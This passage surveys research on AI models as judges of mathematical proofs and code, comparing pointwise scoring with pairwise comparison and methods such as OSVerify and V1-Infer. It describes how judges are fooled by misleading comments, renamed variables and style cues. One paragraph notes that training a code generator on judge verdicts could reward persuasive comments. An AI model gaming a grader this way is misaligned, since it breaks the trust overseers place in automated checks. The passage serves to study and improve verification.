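Most studies of proofs written in ordinary language grade one proof at a time, and a judge can do well at this using cues that would be useless for choosing between a correct and an incorrect proof of the same problem. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for grading proofs from the Open Proof Corpus that rejects every proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and accepts the others only if they contain three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with hyphens. The triangle cue can't distinguish two proofs of the same problem, and the hyphen cue probably can't either if the same model wrote both.

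Other grading errors matter less when a judge compares two solutions. For example, a judge that marks every proof three points too low still puts them in the right order.

The prompt can greatly change how strict a judge is. Mahdavi and colleagues gave 204 competition proofs, most of them incorrect, to Qwen3-30B-A3B. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it rejected 13% of the correct ones. With another prompt, training the judge on expert labels raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. The same training barely changed this share on the short-answer problems, and Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had mostly learned to recognise badly presented proofs.

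GPT-5 also assessed 48 faulty proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It accepted 7 of them (15%), even though a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, had written them. That error rate would be tolerable if half the candidate proofs were correct, but if only one in 50 were correct, GPT-5 would accept about seven faulty proofs for each correct one.

### Trojan-Bench

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made a harder set by taking correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserting errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points out of seven. Two experts checked and graded the resulting 48 solutions, which form the human-made part of Trojan-Bench. Fourteen models then graded them, in one setting without a reference solution or marking scheme.

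The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts' agreement was 0.76. No model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53 without a reference, and none reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme.

Kappa isn't an error rate, and it is a poor measure of how well judges handle close pairs. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so mistaking a 7 for a 6 counts only 1/49 as much as mistaking a 7 for a 0. But that one point may decide the choice between a complete proof and one with a small gap. The experts themselves gave identical marks on only 58% of the solutions, so in many close pairs it would be unclear which solution is better.

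The set is also small, and its errors are artificial. Each solution is a damaged version of a good one, so most of its text reads like a good proof. This probably makes the errors harder to find than those in a typical failed attempt.

### Solutions written by people

Models wrote almost all the solutions discussed so far. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 224 exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, with 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. Human experts graded both sets. The judges also received a reference solution and a marking scheme, which made their task easier than in the blind Trojan-Bench setting. The table shows the share of solutions on which each judge's grade differed from the experts' by at least two points.

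| Judge | Student solutions | Model-written solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker regraded 50 of the student solutions and never differed from the first by two points. All four judges did worse on the students' solutions than on model-written ones, though the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewriting the surface style didn't close the gap. Mao and colleagues found that a language model predicted the next steps less well in the students' solutions than in model-written ones, and they suggest that judges struggle with reasoning unlike what they usually see.

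Gemini 3 Pro's grade was at least two points off on 64 student solutions. In 26 of these, the main problem was how severely to penalize an error, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that the solution didn't contain. In another 20, the experts deducted more points than the judge did for a logical gap, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

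These results suggest that judges would have particular trouble comparing a solution written by a person with one written by a model, though they don't give a pairwise accuracy, since a judge may make the same error on both candidates. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* gives similar evidence. It measures how often a judge scores a solution above the judge's average score for the same question. Qwen3-235B-A22B did this for 90% of correct model-written solutions and 53% of incorrect ones. On correct solutions written by people, the language-model judges did worse than the scoring method that the paper proposes.

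### Checking a proof in pieces

Hard2Verify contains 200 model-written solutions to 80 problems from olympiads and the Putnam, a North American university competition. Experts labelled every step, and a solution is valid only if all its steps are. By that standard, 37 of the 200 solutions are valid.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ask how many invalid solutions a judge can reject while rejecting few valid ones. They deliberately chose a weak judge, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems too hard for the judge to solve reliably. When it could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, a single judgment per solution caught 54.4% of the invalid solutions in Hard2Verify.

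Judging can be improved by voting, in which the same model judges the solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of the verdicts are negative. This caught 69.2%, but on another of the test sets the benefit levelled off as the number of judgments grew. Averaging can also hide the one judgment that found the error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training a model for olympiad problems, reports that when verdicts on a proof conflicted, the lowest one often pointed to a real gap. But giving priority to proofs with fewer zero scores did not increase the final number of problems solved. A low verdict can also be mistaken, so someone has to check the objection.

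OSVerify, the method that Nie and colleagues propose, does this check separately:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, unless it is already short enough.
2. For each part, and for the whole solution, the model lists possible errors. It always has the full problem and solution in view.
3. In a new prompt, the model assesses one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
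4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error received. If the score reaches a threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

In the proof about primes, the second step might produce the objection that two even factors only guarantee divisibility by 4. The third step is then to answer a specific question, which is easier than looking for any possible error. The objection is real, but whether it is minor or substantial depends on how much detail the marker expects.

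OSVerify caught 84.7% of the invalid solutions in Hard2Verify. The table shows the share caught on all three of the paper's test sets, with the same 5% limit:

| Method | Hard2Verify | Putnam100 | FirstProof-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judgment | 54.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting | 69.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 84.7% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, extra training for step 3 | 83.2% | 89.6% | 62.3% |

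The zeros mean that a single judgment rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every solution. FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems, which may be why all the methods did worse on it than on Hard2Verify.

If the Hard2Verify rates also held within mixed pairs, the earlier formula would give pairwise accuracies of at least 75% for a single judgment, 82% for voting and 90% for OSVerify. The true figures could well be lower, because a mixed pair contains a valid and an invalid solution to the same problem, while the valid solutions in Hard2Verify probably come disproportionately from the easier problems.

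The limit also allows only one false rejection, because there are just 37 valid solutions. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for voting and OSVerify on the same solutions they used to report results, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would on new solutions.

The large gain from training on Putnam100 also calls for some caution. The valid solutions in that set are published official ones, while models wrote the invalid ones, so the training may partly have taught the model to tell the two styles apart. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions, training didn't help. Nie and colleagues offer another explanation, that the untrained version was already confirming nearly every real error the second step found.

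### Rewriting the proof before checking it

When Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge each step of a proof and accept the proof only if every step passed, it accepted fewer incorrect proofs but rejected many more correct ones, and overall accuracy fell. Because one wrong objection is enough to reject a proof, a judge that wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, independently, will reject about a third of correct 20-step proofs.

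Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite a proof before checking it. A model turns the proof into a series of blocks that each state in ordinary language what they assume, what they conclude and why. The model can then compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences. Next, it checks each block separately, assuming the results that the block relies on. With another prompt, a model collects the objections and decides which matter. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

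One of their examples is a faulty solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves early on that a set S can't contain both d and −d. Much later, it uses this result as if it showed that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. The later passage sounds like a reminder of the earlier one. The rewritten block puts what the solution proved next to the step that uses it, and the checker found the mismatch.

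Barkallah and colleagues also tested what happens without the rewriting. In one version, GPT-5.4 mini saw each original step of a Hard2Verify solution on its own. In another, it assessed one step at a time but could see the full solution. Both versions had a worse balance between finding faulty steps and raising false alarms than the full method. A checker that sees only a single step could still catch the gap in the proof about primes, because the bad inference is all in one line, but it couldn't catch the error about S without knowing what the solution had proved earlier.

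On Hard2Verify, the full method and an ordinary judge using the same model each found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the full method raised 28% fewer false alarms. When Nie and colleagues used the full method to find possible errors and OSVerify to check them, the combination caught 94.4% of the invalid solutions within the 5% limit.

Errors in research papers are much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a known error, and both methods missed about 40% of these errors even after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Stronger models also miss errors in research proofs. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra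 found no errors in the draft in twelve independent rounds of checking. OSVerify, which Liu helped to develop, then used the older GPT-5.6 Sol to find an error that affected three places in the proof.

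## Is comparing two solutions side by side better than scoring each alone?

Most proof judges score one solution at a time, so they can choose between two candidates only when the scores differ. Jiang and colleagues had ten judges score each program in a pair from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. Depending on the judge, the two scores were equal for between 37% and 60% of pairs. The table compares these scores with the same judges' accuracy when they read both programs together. All figures are percentages of pairs.

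| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Tie | Incorrect program scored higher | Pointwise accuracy, ties split evenly | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 46.6 | 7.3 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 7.6 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 49.2 | 11.4 | 64.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1 | 56.3 | 16.6 | 55.2 | 65.3 |

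Pairwise judging beats scoring each solution alone by 5 to 10.5 points if ties are broken at random, and by 28 to 38 points if ties count as failures, as they do in ranking error.

When QwQ-32B scored two programs separately and gave them different scores, the correct one had the higher score 86% of the time. If it is equally accurate on those pairs when it reads both programs together, its overall pairwise accuracy implies that it picks the correct program in about 63% of the pairs it had scored as ties. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so on this assumption side-by-side comparison adds some information that the separate scores miss, but not much.

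Ties aren't the only problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the incorrect program the higher score in 31% of pairs and the correct one in only 21%.

### When most programs get full marks

Singh and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for one problem and then scored each program separately from 1 to 10. The problem gives a list of group sizes and a list of numbers, and asks for the first number that divides each group's size. Only four of the programs were correct. The model gave full marks to 12 programs, three of them correct, and gave the fourth correct program a 3. Picking at random from the 12 would succeed 25% of the time, no better than picking at random from all 16.

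The tie-breaking rule took the first program in the list. That program tries every number for every group, which gives the right output but takes too long on large inputs. A judge that traces it on a small example will find nothing wrong. When the model compared the programs in pairs, the winner was a correct program that lists the divisors of each group size and looks them up. Singh and colleagues argue that the difference in speed is easier to notice when the programs are side by side.

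Scores from separate calls also have no fixed scale. The pointwise prompt defines 10 as correct and robust, 5 as borderline and 1 as incorrect, so the judge has to decide in each call what deserves an 8. On another problem, the judge gave an 8 to the only correct program of the 16 and a 10 to an incorrect one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the judge may have marked the correct program down for being longer. The correct program won all its pairwise comparisons. A judge that compares two programs only has to rank them, and if it is strict in that call, it is probably strict with both.

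### How V1-Infer chooses from a pool

Comparing every pair in a pool of 16 candidate solutions would take 120 comparisons. V1-Infer, the method Singh and colleagues propose, uses 16, 32 or 48. In each comparison, the judge reads two solutions and rates each from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie.

V1-Infer gives decisive wins more weight than narrow ones. If the two ratings are r₁ and r₂, the weight of the comparison is

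w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, 0.1).

A 10–1 win has a weight of 1, and a 7–6 win has a weight of 0.11. The minimum of 0.1 only matters for ties, which would otherwise have no weight. Each candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

score = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w),

where the sums cover all the candidate's comparisons, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose a candidate beats one opponent 9–3, loses to another 6–7 and ties with a third. The weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.1, so its score is (0.67 + 0 + 0.05) / 0.88, or about 0.82. Without the weights it would be 0.5.

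The formula takes no account of how good the opponents were, so a candidate could get a perfect score by beating a few bad ones. V1-Infer tries to prevent this by choosing the pairs in two phases:

1. **Coverage.** It first pairs the candidates at random. Any candidate that has met fewer than two opponents then gets a new one, chosen to have the closest score so far. This continues until every candidate has met at least two.
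2. **Tournament.** It ranks the candidates by score and pairs each with one of the next eight below it, again choosing the closest score. If two possible opponents are equally close, it prefers one that the candidate hasn't met. It then updates the scores and repeats the process until it has used up the comparisons. Chess players call this a Swiss tournament.

The tournament compares candidates that the earlier results can't separate, although random pairing may work just as well. With 16 candidates, the coverage phase alone needs about 16 comparisons, so the tournament matters mainly with the larger budgets.

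### How much V1-Infer gains

Singh and colleagues had models judge 16 of their own solutions to each problem. The table shows how many percentage points V1-Infer added to selection accuracy compared with scoring each solution once. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, and HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Benchmark | Problems | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
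| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| CodeContests | 165 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | +10.0 | +6.7 |

On CodeContests, this raised gpt-oss-20b from 66.1% to 73.3% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. The HMMT gains amount to only three problems for one model and two for the other, though they look large.

Selection helps most where a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a single attempt by gpt-oss-20b was correct 40.2% of the time, and using 48 comparisons to choose from 16 attempts raised this to 63.9%. On the easy problems, a single attempt was already correct 99.3% of the time.

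The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because pointwise scoring used 16 judge calls per problem and V1-Infer could use up to 48. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at 64 total calls each, including the calls that wrote the programs. Pointwise scoring wrote 32 programs and scored each once, while V1-Infer wrote 16 and made 48 comparisons. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, pointwise scoring averaged about 33% on the coding benchmarks and V1-Infer averaged 45%, even though V1-Infer had half as many programs to choose from.

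Even this comparison favours pairwise judging somewhat, since a prompt with two programs costs more than a prompt with one. Buvanesh and colleagues measured cost in dollars and averaged several pointwise scores for each candidate. On LiveCodeBench v6, with 128 candidates, pointwise scoring and V1-Infer reached similar peak accuracies. Averaging also breaks ties, so some of the advantage of pairwise judging for code probably comes from breaking ties rather than from seeing the programs together.

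Pairwise judging also did better than pointwise scoring when models were trained to judge. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them, one judging programs alone and the other in pairs. Both got a reward only when a rating was close to the truth, meaning near the top of the scale for a correct program and near the bottom for an incorrect one. Without this rule, the models learned to give safe, middling scores. The version trained on pairs selected better, with 53.9% against 47.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, and leads of 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 on CodeContests. But on CodeContests it also wrote better programs, by about 6 points, so most of its lead there may have nothing to do with judging.

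### An answer of 576 that should be 1/576

Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from HMMT in which comparison changes the verdict completely. The problem says that x, y and z are positive real numbers with

x^(log₂ yz) = 2⁸ · 3⁴,

y^(log₂ zx) = 2⁹ · 3⁶,

z^(log₂ xy) = 2⁵ · 3¹⁰,

and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz.

Let X, Y and Z be the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives X(Y + Z) = 8 + 4 log₂ 3, and the other two work the same way. Every term on the left is a product of two logarithms, so changing the signs of X, Y and Z together leaves the equations true. One solution is x = 4, y = 8, z = 18, with a product of 576. Changing the signs of the logarithms gives x = 1/4, y = 1/8, z = 1/18, with a product of 1/576, which is the correct answer.

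Of 128 solutions written by gpt-oss-20b, 45 reached 1/576 and 67 reached 576, so a majority vote picks 576, which is wrong. The faulty solutions assume that x, y and z are greater than 1, although the problem only requires them to be positive. A judge can easily miss this mistake, because 4, 8 and 18 satisfy all three equations and substituting them back in reveals no error.

Buvanesh and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b score one of the faulty solutions 20 times on its own. The solution got a 10 in 19 of the 20 calls, for an average of 9.95. They then had it scored 20 times in random groups of four, as their method, SCORPIO, does. Its average fell to 2.60, and it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the calls.

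In one of those groups, three solutions answered 576 and one answered 1/576. The judge first noted that the final answers differed, then checked whether the logarithms could be negative and concluded that they could. It gave the 1/576 solution a 10 and the other three a 1, so it wasn't just favoring the majority answer. The different answer gave it a specific question to settle, much as OSVerify gives a model one proposed error to check at a time.

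If all four solutions had made the same assumption, there would have been no disagreement to investigate. In about 14% of random groups that include the faulty solution, every solution would answer 576. That is two or three groups in 20, which fits the three calls that didn't return a 1 or a 2. Those three ratings must have averaged at least 6 for the overall average to be 2.60.

A shared mistake can't mislead a judge in this way on a mixed pair, since one of the solutions is correct. It matters more in a large pool where correct solutions are rare. If only one of the 128 solutions were correct, each round would group it with three others, and the remaining 124 would be compared only with other wrong solutions. If these 124 all shared one mistake, most of them could keep scores near 10, and the correct solution would have little chance of standing out.

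Buvanesh and colleagues also found that judges made fewer systematic ranking errors on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench v6 when they scored candidates together rather than alone. But on LiveCodeBench v6, judges made more of these errors when scoring eight candidates together than when scoring smaller groups.

### Order effects

Pointwise scoring can't have an order effect, because the judge sees only one candidate. Jiang and colleagues found that the accuracy of pairwise judges on CodeJudgeBench changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct candidate came first or second.

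The direction of the order effect varies between judges and sometimes between tasks. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second candidate in code generation, repair and test writing. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct program came first, and better on repair when it came second. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro least. Jiang and colleagues still report in the 2026 version of their paper that every model they tested was sensitive to order.

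A gap of 14 points means that the judge changed its verdict on at least 14% of pairs. The true share can be much higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if moving the correct candidate to second place changes the verdict from right to wrong on 20% of pairs and from wrong to right on another 20%, accuracy stays the same even though 40% of verdicts changed.

Showing each pair in both orders reveals these changes but doubles the cost. It also doesn't tell the researcher which verdict was right.

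Order effects matter most when a candidate has to win several comparisons. As judges of code generation, AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same pairwise accuracy, at 72.9% and 72.4%. But when a correct program had to beat every incorrect one in a pool of five programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did so in 30% of cases with AceReason as the judge and 37% with Qwen3-14B. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger preference for one position.

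### When both candidates are right, or both are wrong

A judge that scores each solution alone can reject both, but a pairwise judge that has to name a winner can't. Either choice is fine when both solutions are correct, but when both are wrong, the forced choice credits a wrong solution and can raise its ranking.

Pairwise judging can go wrong when most pairs contain two incorrect programs, as in an example from Singh and colleagues. Only one of their 16 programs was correct, so 105 of the 120 possible pairs contained two incorrect ones, and pairwise judging ranked the correct program last. The problem asks for the largest number that appears in exactly one stretch of k neighbouring entries in a list. The program ranked first counted every appearance of a number across all the stretches, so a number that appeared twice in one stretch was counted twice. Pointwise scoring gave all 16 programs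 a 10 and picked the correct one only because it happened to be listed first.

V1-Infer's weights are meant to limit such damage by counting a 10–9 win much less than a 10–1 win. But the score is a ratio, so if all of a candidate's comparisons are close, small differences still determine its rank. V1-Infer also returns a top-ranked candidate even when the judge gave every candidate low ratings.

When two answers are both correct or both incorrect, a judge can't choose between them on correctness. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) examined what else affects the verdict, in a study where about 58% of the pairs were of this kind. One cue was what the paper calls echo, where a model fails to stop after its final answer and starts repeating itself. In 500 of these pairs where neither answer had any echo, OpenAI's o3 preferred answer A 65% of the time. Adding repetition to A lowered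 this to 29%, and adding it to B instead raised it to 81%.

On 108 mixed pairs, where one answer is right and the other is wrong, adding repetition to A rather than B made a difference of only 7 points, compared with 52 points on the other pairs. The confidence interval for the mixed pairs runs from 21 points to a slight effect in the opposite direction, so repetition may still matter somewhat on these pairs, but it clearly matters much less than on the others.

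### Ranking models is easier than choosing an answer

Remeli and Hardt mainly wanted to know whether pairwise verdicts can rank whole models. They had judges compare models' answers without a reference answer, and estimated each model's strength, θ, from its wins and losses. They modeled the chance that model i beats model j as 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)). They then compared the resulting ranking with one based on the models' actual accuracy.

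With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, SimpleQA, they ordered 20% differently. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of them itself. The other four benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, assorted reasoning tasks and school mathematics (GSM8K). None of the five tests coding, and GSM8K is far easier than HMMT.

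A judge that is often wrong can still rank models well, because a ranking combines many verdicts. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 50%, independently of each other. Then A alone is right on 40% of questions, B alone is right on 10%, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 50%. If the judge picks the correct answer on only 65% of the questions where one model is right, and picks each model equally often on the rest, A wins 54.5% of all comparisons. Over 1,000 questions, the chance that B comes out ahead is about 0.2%. But when the same judge is used to choose between two answers, it will pick the wrong one in 35% of the pairs where one is right and the other is wrong.

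The example assumes that the judge's mistakes don't favour either model. To cancel A's lead, a judge that preferred B's style would have to pick B in 59% of the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style, and for judges' preference for models from their own family, changed the rankings only slightly. Some superficial cues even helped. Answers that contained repetition were more often wrong, so a judge that disliked repetition tended to favour the more accurate model.

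Judges don't always need to compare answers to rank models well. On average, stronger judges such as gpt-oss-120b and o3 ranked models about as well by marking each answer right or wrong as by comparing answers. Comparison helped weak judges more. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's ranking disagreed with the accuracy ranking on 20% of model pairs when it compared answers and 38% when it marked them one at a time. Google's Gemma 3 27B was an exception. It marked 91% of attempted answers correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models, so marking answers individually gave a better ranking than comparing them.

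In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data, which many researchers would find acceptable. But choosing the response with the highest score gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

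GPT-5's scores agreed with the reference scores mostly because both reflected differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, and these differences accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. The rule that rejects every proof about triangles has the same weakness, since it cannot separate a correct proof from an incorrect proof of the same statement.

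Including a clearly bad response in the test set can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four apart. These are chat responses, and the reference scores measure quality rather than correctness, so the figures don't apply directly to code or mathematics. However, Landesberg reports the same pattern on mathematics problems where each answer is either right or wrong.

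Ties were again part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the pointwise scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these responses apart, even though it had scored them equally. Its accuracy rose with the difference in quality, from 66% for the closest pairs to 94% for the most unequal.

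Comparison can still do worse than pointwise scoring once token use is taken into account. Landesberg found this when the judge chose among four responses by comparing every pair, both with GPT-4.1-mini and, in a smaller trial, with GPT-5.

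## Which parts of a solution does the judge rely on?

Two responses to the same problem usually differ in more than their code or final answer. They can also include comments, an explanation and sometimes a reasoning trace. This extra text could help a judge by providing evidence, such as a false assumption. It could also make an answer look well supported even when it is wrong.

If the text contains evidence, the judge should get better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but if it only makes answers look well supported, the judge should accept more of both. In a pairwise test, text that makes both candidates look better by the same amount gives neither an advantage. So if adding text raises pairwise accuracy, the text with the correct candidate must differ in some useful way from the text with the incorrect one.

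### Code with and without the surrounding text

Jiang and colleagues showed 12 judges code-generation pairs in three forms. Three of the models that wrote programs for CodeJudgeBench produced the pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Full response | Code with comments | Code alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.0 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
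| QwQ-32B | 75.5 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.6 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.0 | 72.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| RM-R1-32B | 67.2 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| RM-R1-14B | 66.5 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 65.3 | 64.6 | 63.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 61.0 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.3 |

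The full response gave the highest accuracy on average and for 10 of the 12 judges. Removing the explanation lowered accuracy by about one point, and removing the comments as well lowered it by about one more.

Nearly all the benefit of explanations came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, where they raised the judges' average accuracy by 3.3 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs, they raised it by less than 0.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually writes only code, so there were no explanations to remove, and the overall average uses the same score for it with and without explanations. An explanation can therefore help more than the overall average suggests, depending on which model wrote it.

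The effect of explanations also depends on the judge. On programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, explanations raised accuracy by 7 points for Skywork-Critic-70B and 6 for RM-R1-32B, but lowered it by 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. That drop is only 15 of 512 verdicts, so it could easily be chance.

The two most accurate judges in the table are the only two that did not do best with the full response. This may be because a judge that can work out what a program does gains little from a description of it. The pattern is weak, though, because Claude 4 Sonnet scored almost the same with the full response as with the code alone, and explanations did help QwQ-32B, which is nearly as accurate as those two.

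Since these are pairwise accuracies, the gains mean that the extra text contained some evidence about which program was correct, though not necessarily evidence about the program's logic. For example, incorrect programs might tend to come with shorter or vaguer explanations, and a judge could use that without understanding the code.

### When the comments are misleading

If candidate A in the first example had the comment "also works when every number is negative", a judge might overlook the program's fault, even though the comment wouldn't change what it does.

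For the 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues altered the candidates in similar ways and report that every judge was sensitive to misleading comments and renamed variables. Neither change affects what a program does, so a judge that relied only on the program's behaviour would keep its verdict, apart from random variation between runs.

Moon et al. (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how six alterations to code affect judges' scores, using correct and incorrect solutions to 200 tasks in each of five programming languages. Longer variable names, comments declaring the code correct and appeals to an authority generally raised the scores, while other alterations unfairly lowered them. All the judges were affected, and larger models were not reliably more robust. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points.

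Telling the judges to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem. The judge can't run the tests it writes, so it still has to predict what the program will return, and a comment can influence that prediction. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this step directly by asking 17 models to predict the output of programs. Misleading text in the code lowered performance by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. Lam and colleagues found that models often rely on the text instead of following the code.

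The same shortcut can explain why ordinary comments help. An accurate comment saves the judge some work and prevents some tracing errors. But if a comment describes what the code was supposed to do, the judge may miss that the code does something else. Models write such comments without trying to deceive, since the comment usually comes from the same misunderstanding as the bug.

For most judges, CodeJudgeBench's natural responses evidently contain more useful than harmful text. That could change if someone used a judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the programs, because the training might also reward comments that persuade the judge. A persuasive comment does the most damage in a comparison when only the incorrect program has it.

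### Swapping the final answers in mathematics

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had four open-weight models judge pairs of mathematics solutions, the strongest models being Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B. They then swapped the two final answers in each pair, left the working unchanged, and asked the models to judge again.

The judges gave the same verdict as before in 71% to 79% of cases, a different one in 12% to 21%, and no usable verdict in the rest. In another test, the researchers replaced every number in both the working and the final answer with an X, and told the judges to assess only the reasoning. The verdict stayed the same in 45% to 63% of cases.

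The swap test doesn't establish Stephan and colleagues' conclusion that the judges relied heavily on writing style. Suppose a solution correctly works out that 48 + 24 = 72, but the swap changes its last line to 68. A judge that follows the working could reasonably keep its verdict in favour of this solution, although one that checks only the final answer should change it. Swapping also changes nothing if both solutions had the same answer, so any such pairs in the sample would raise the share of unchanged verdicts.

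The masked solutions are better evidence, because a judge can't check arithmetic without numbers. But they still contain the solution's plan, and a plan such as "multiply the price by the number of tickets, then subtract the discount" can be right or wrong whatever the numbers are. Verdicts also changed in 26% to 37% of the masked cases, so the numbers did matter.

### Predicting verdicts from style

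Stephan and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts. In the 2024 version of their paper, a small language model given the whole prompt correctly predicted 64% to 68% of the verdicts. In the 2025 version, which used newer judges, classifiers using simple features of style correctly predicted 70% to 75%. One of these features was the sequence of parts of speech, which contains no mathematics.

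A judge's verdicts could be this predictable even if it ignored style. Models differ in style, and some are right much more often than others. A classifier that learns to recognise the better model's style can predict that the judge will prefer that model's solution. The prediction will often be right, because a judge that checks every step will usually prefer that solution.

The mixed pairs are more informative because they include cases where the better model is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B was the best judge overall in the 2025 version. When Qwen 2.5 14B had solved a competition problem and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B had not, 95% of Llama's verdicts were correct. But when Gemma was right and Llama's own solution was wrong, only 14.5% of Llama's 62 verdicts were correct. Stephan and colleagues found the same tendency to favor the better model's solution across many pairs of models, and suggest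 that better models write more convincingly.

Part of this may have causes other than writing. In the second example, the judge had already failed to solve the problem itself, so it probably repeated its own mistake. And when a very weak model is right and a strong one is wrong, the weak model's answer may follow from poor working, which a judge has some reason to distrust. A fair test of style would be to rewrite the same solution in different ways. Mao and colleagues did this with students' solutions, and surface style was at least not the main problem there.

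### The same question with current judges

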